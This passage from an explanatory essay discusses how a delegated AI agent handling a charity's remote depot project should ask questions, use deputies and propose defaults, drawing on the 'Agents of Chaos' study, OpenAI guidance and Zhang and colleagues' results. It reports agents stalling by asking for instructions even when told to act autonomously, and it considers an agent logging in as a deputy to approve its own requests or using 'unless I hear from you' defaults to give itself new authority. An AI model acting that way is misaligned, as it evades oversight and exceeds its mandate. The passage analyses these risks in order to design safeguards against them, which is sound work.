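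A named deputy could also stop the agent, or approve a change that the charity is too far away to approve in time. Under OpenAI's rules, only the original user or developer can widen a scope, so the charity would have to name the deputy when it sets the scope. The evidence that deputies help comes from trusts and human organizations, because the simulated users in the tests above have no deputies. The charity should at least make sure the agent can't log in as the deputy and approve its own requests.

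### When questions defeat the purpose

People delegate work to avoid deciding every step, and an agent that keeps asking for instructions returns those decisions to them. The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely used their timers and task lists to make progress alone. They usually asked for detailed instructions instead. Even an agent that the researchers had told to act autonomously did this. Faulty timers may have contributed, but the researchers did not see the agents become more independent after fixing the timers.

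Asking too many questions can also make an agent less safe. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. The charity's director might read the first five requests carefully, then approve the fiftieth without opening it, even though it would spend the whole remaining budget.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that how much asking helps depends on the job. Across all tasks, plain questions raised the success rate by only about two percentage points on the shopping website but by 18 at the retailer. In the website tasks they got right, agents that asked questions also took about twice as long to adapt to a change as agents that didn't.

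On the shopping website, only 36% of plain questions were about something the agent still needed to find out. With the ledger, the figure rose to 46%, presumably because an agent that keeps track of what it knows is less likely to ask about it again. So the objection is strong against an agent that asks whatever occurs to it, but weaker if the agent asks a few questions about expensive or irreversible steps.

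Asking several questions in one message should reduce the burden further. The list in OpenAI's London example lets the traveler correct the flights, the hotel and the budget in a single reply. Zhang and colleagues did not compare batches with single questions, so the evidence for batching is indirect. People may also answer a long list carelessly.

At the depot, where each answer takes 40 days, the agent should ask as much as it can before the job starts. For later questions, the charity could let the agent propose a default: "I will buy the 20-kilowatt model unless I hear from you by day 50." The work could then continue without the agent having to guess what silence means. The charity should allow this only for choices already within the mandate, such as the size of a generator. If the agent could also write "I will switch to solar unless I hear from you", it could give itself new authority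 whenever the link was down.
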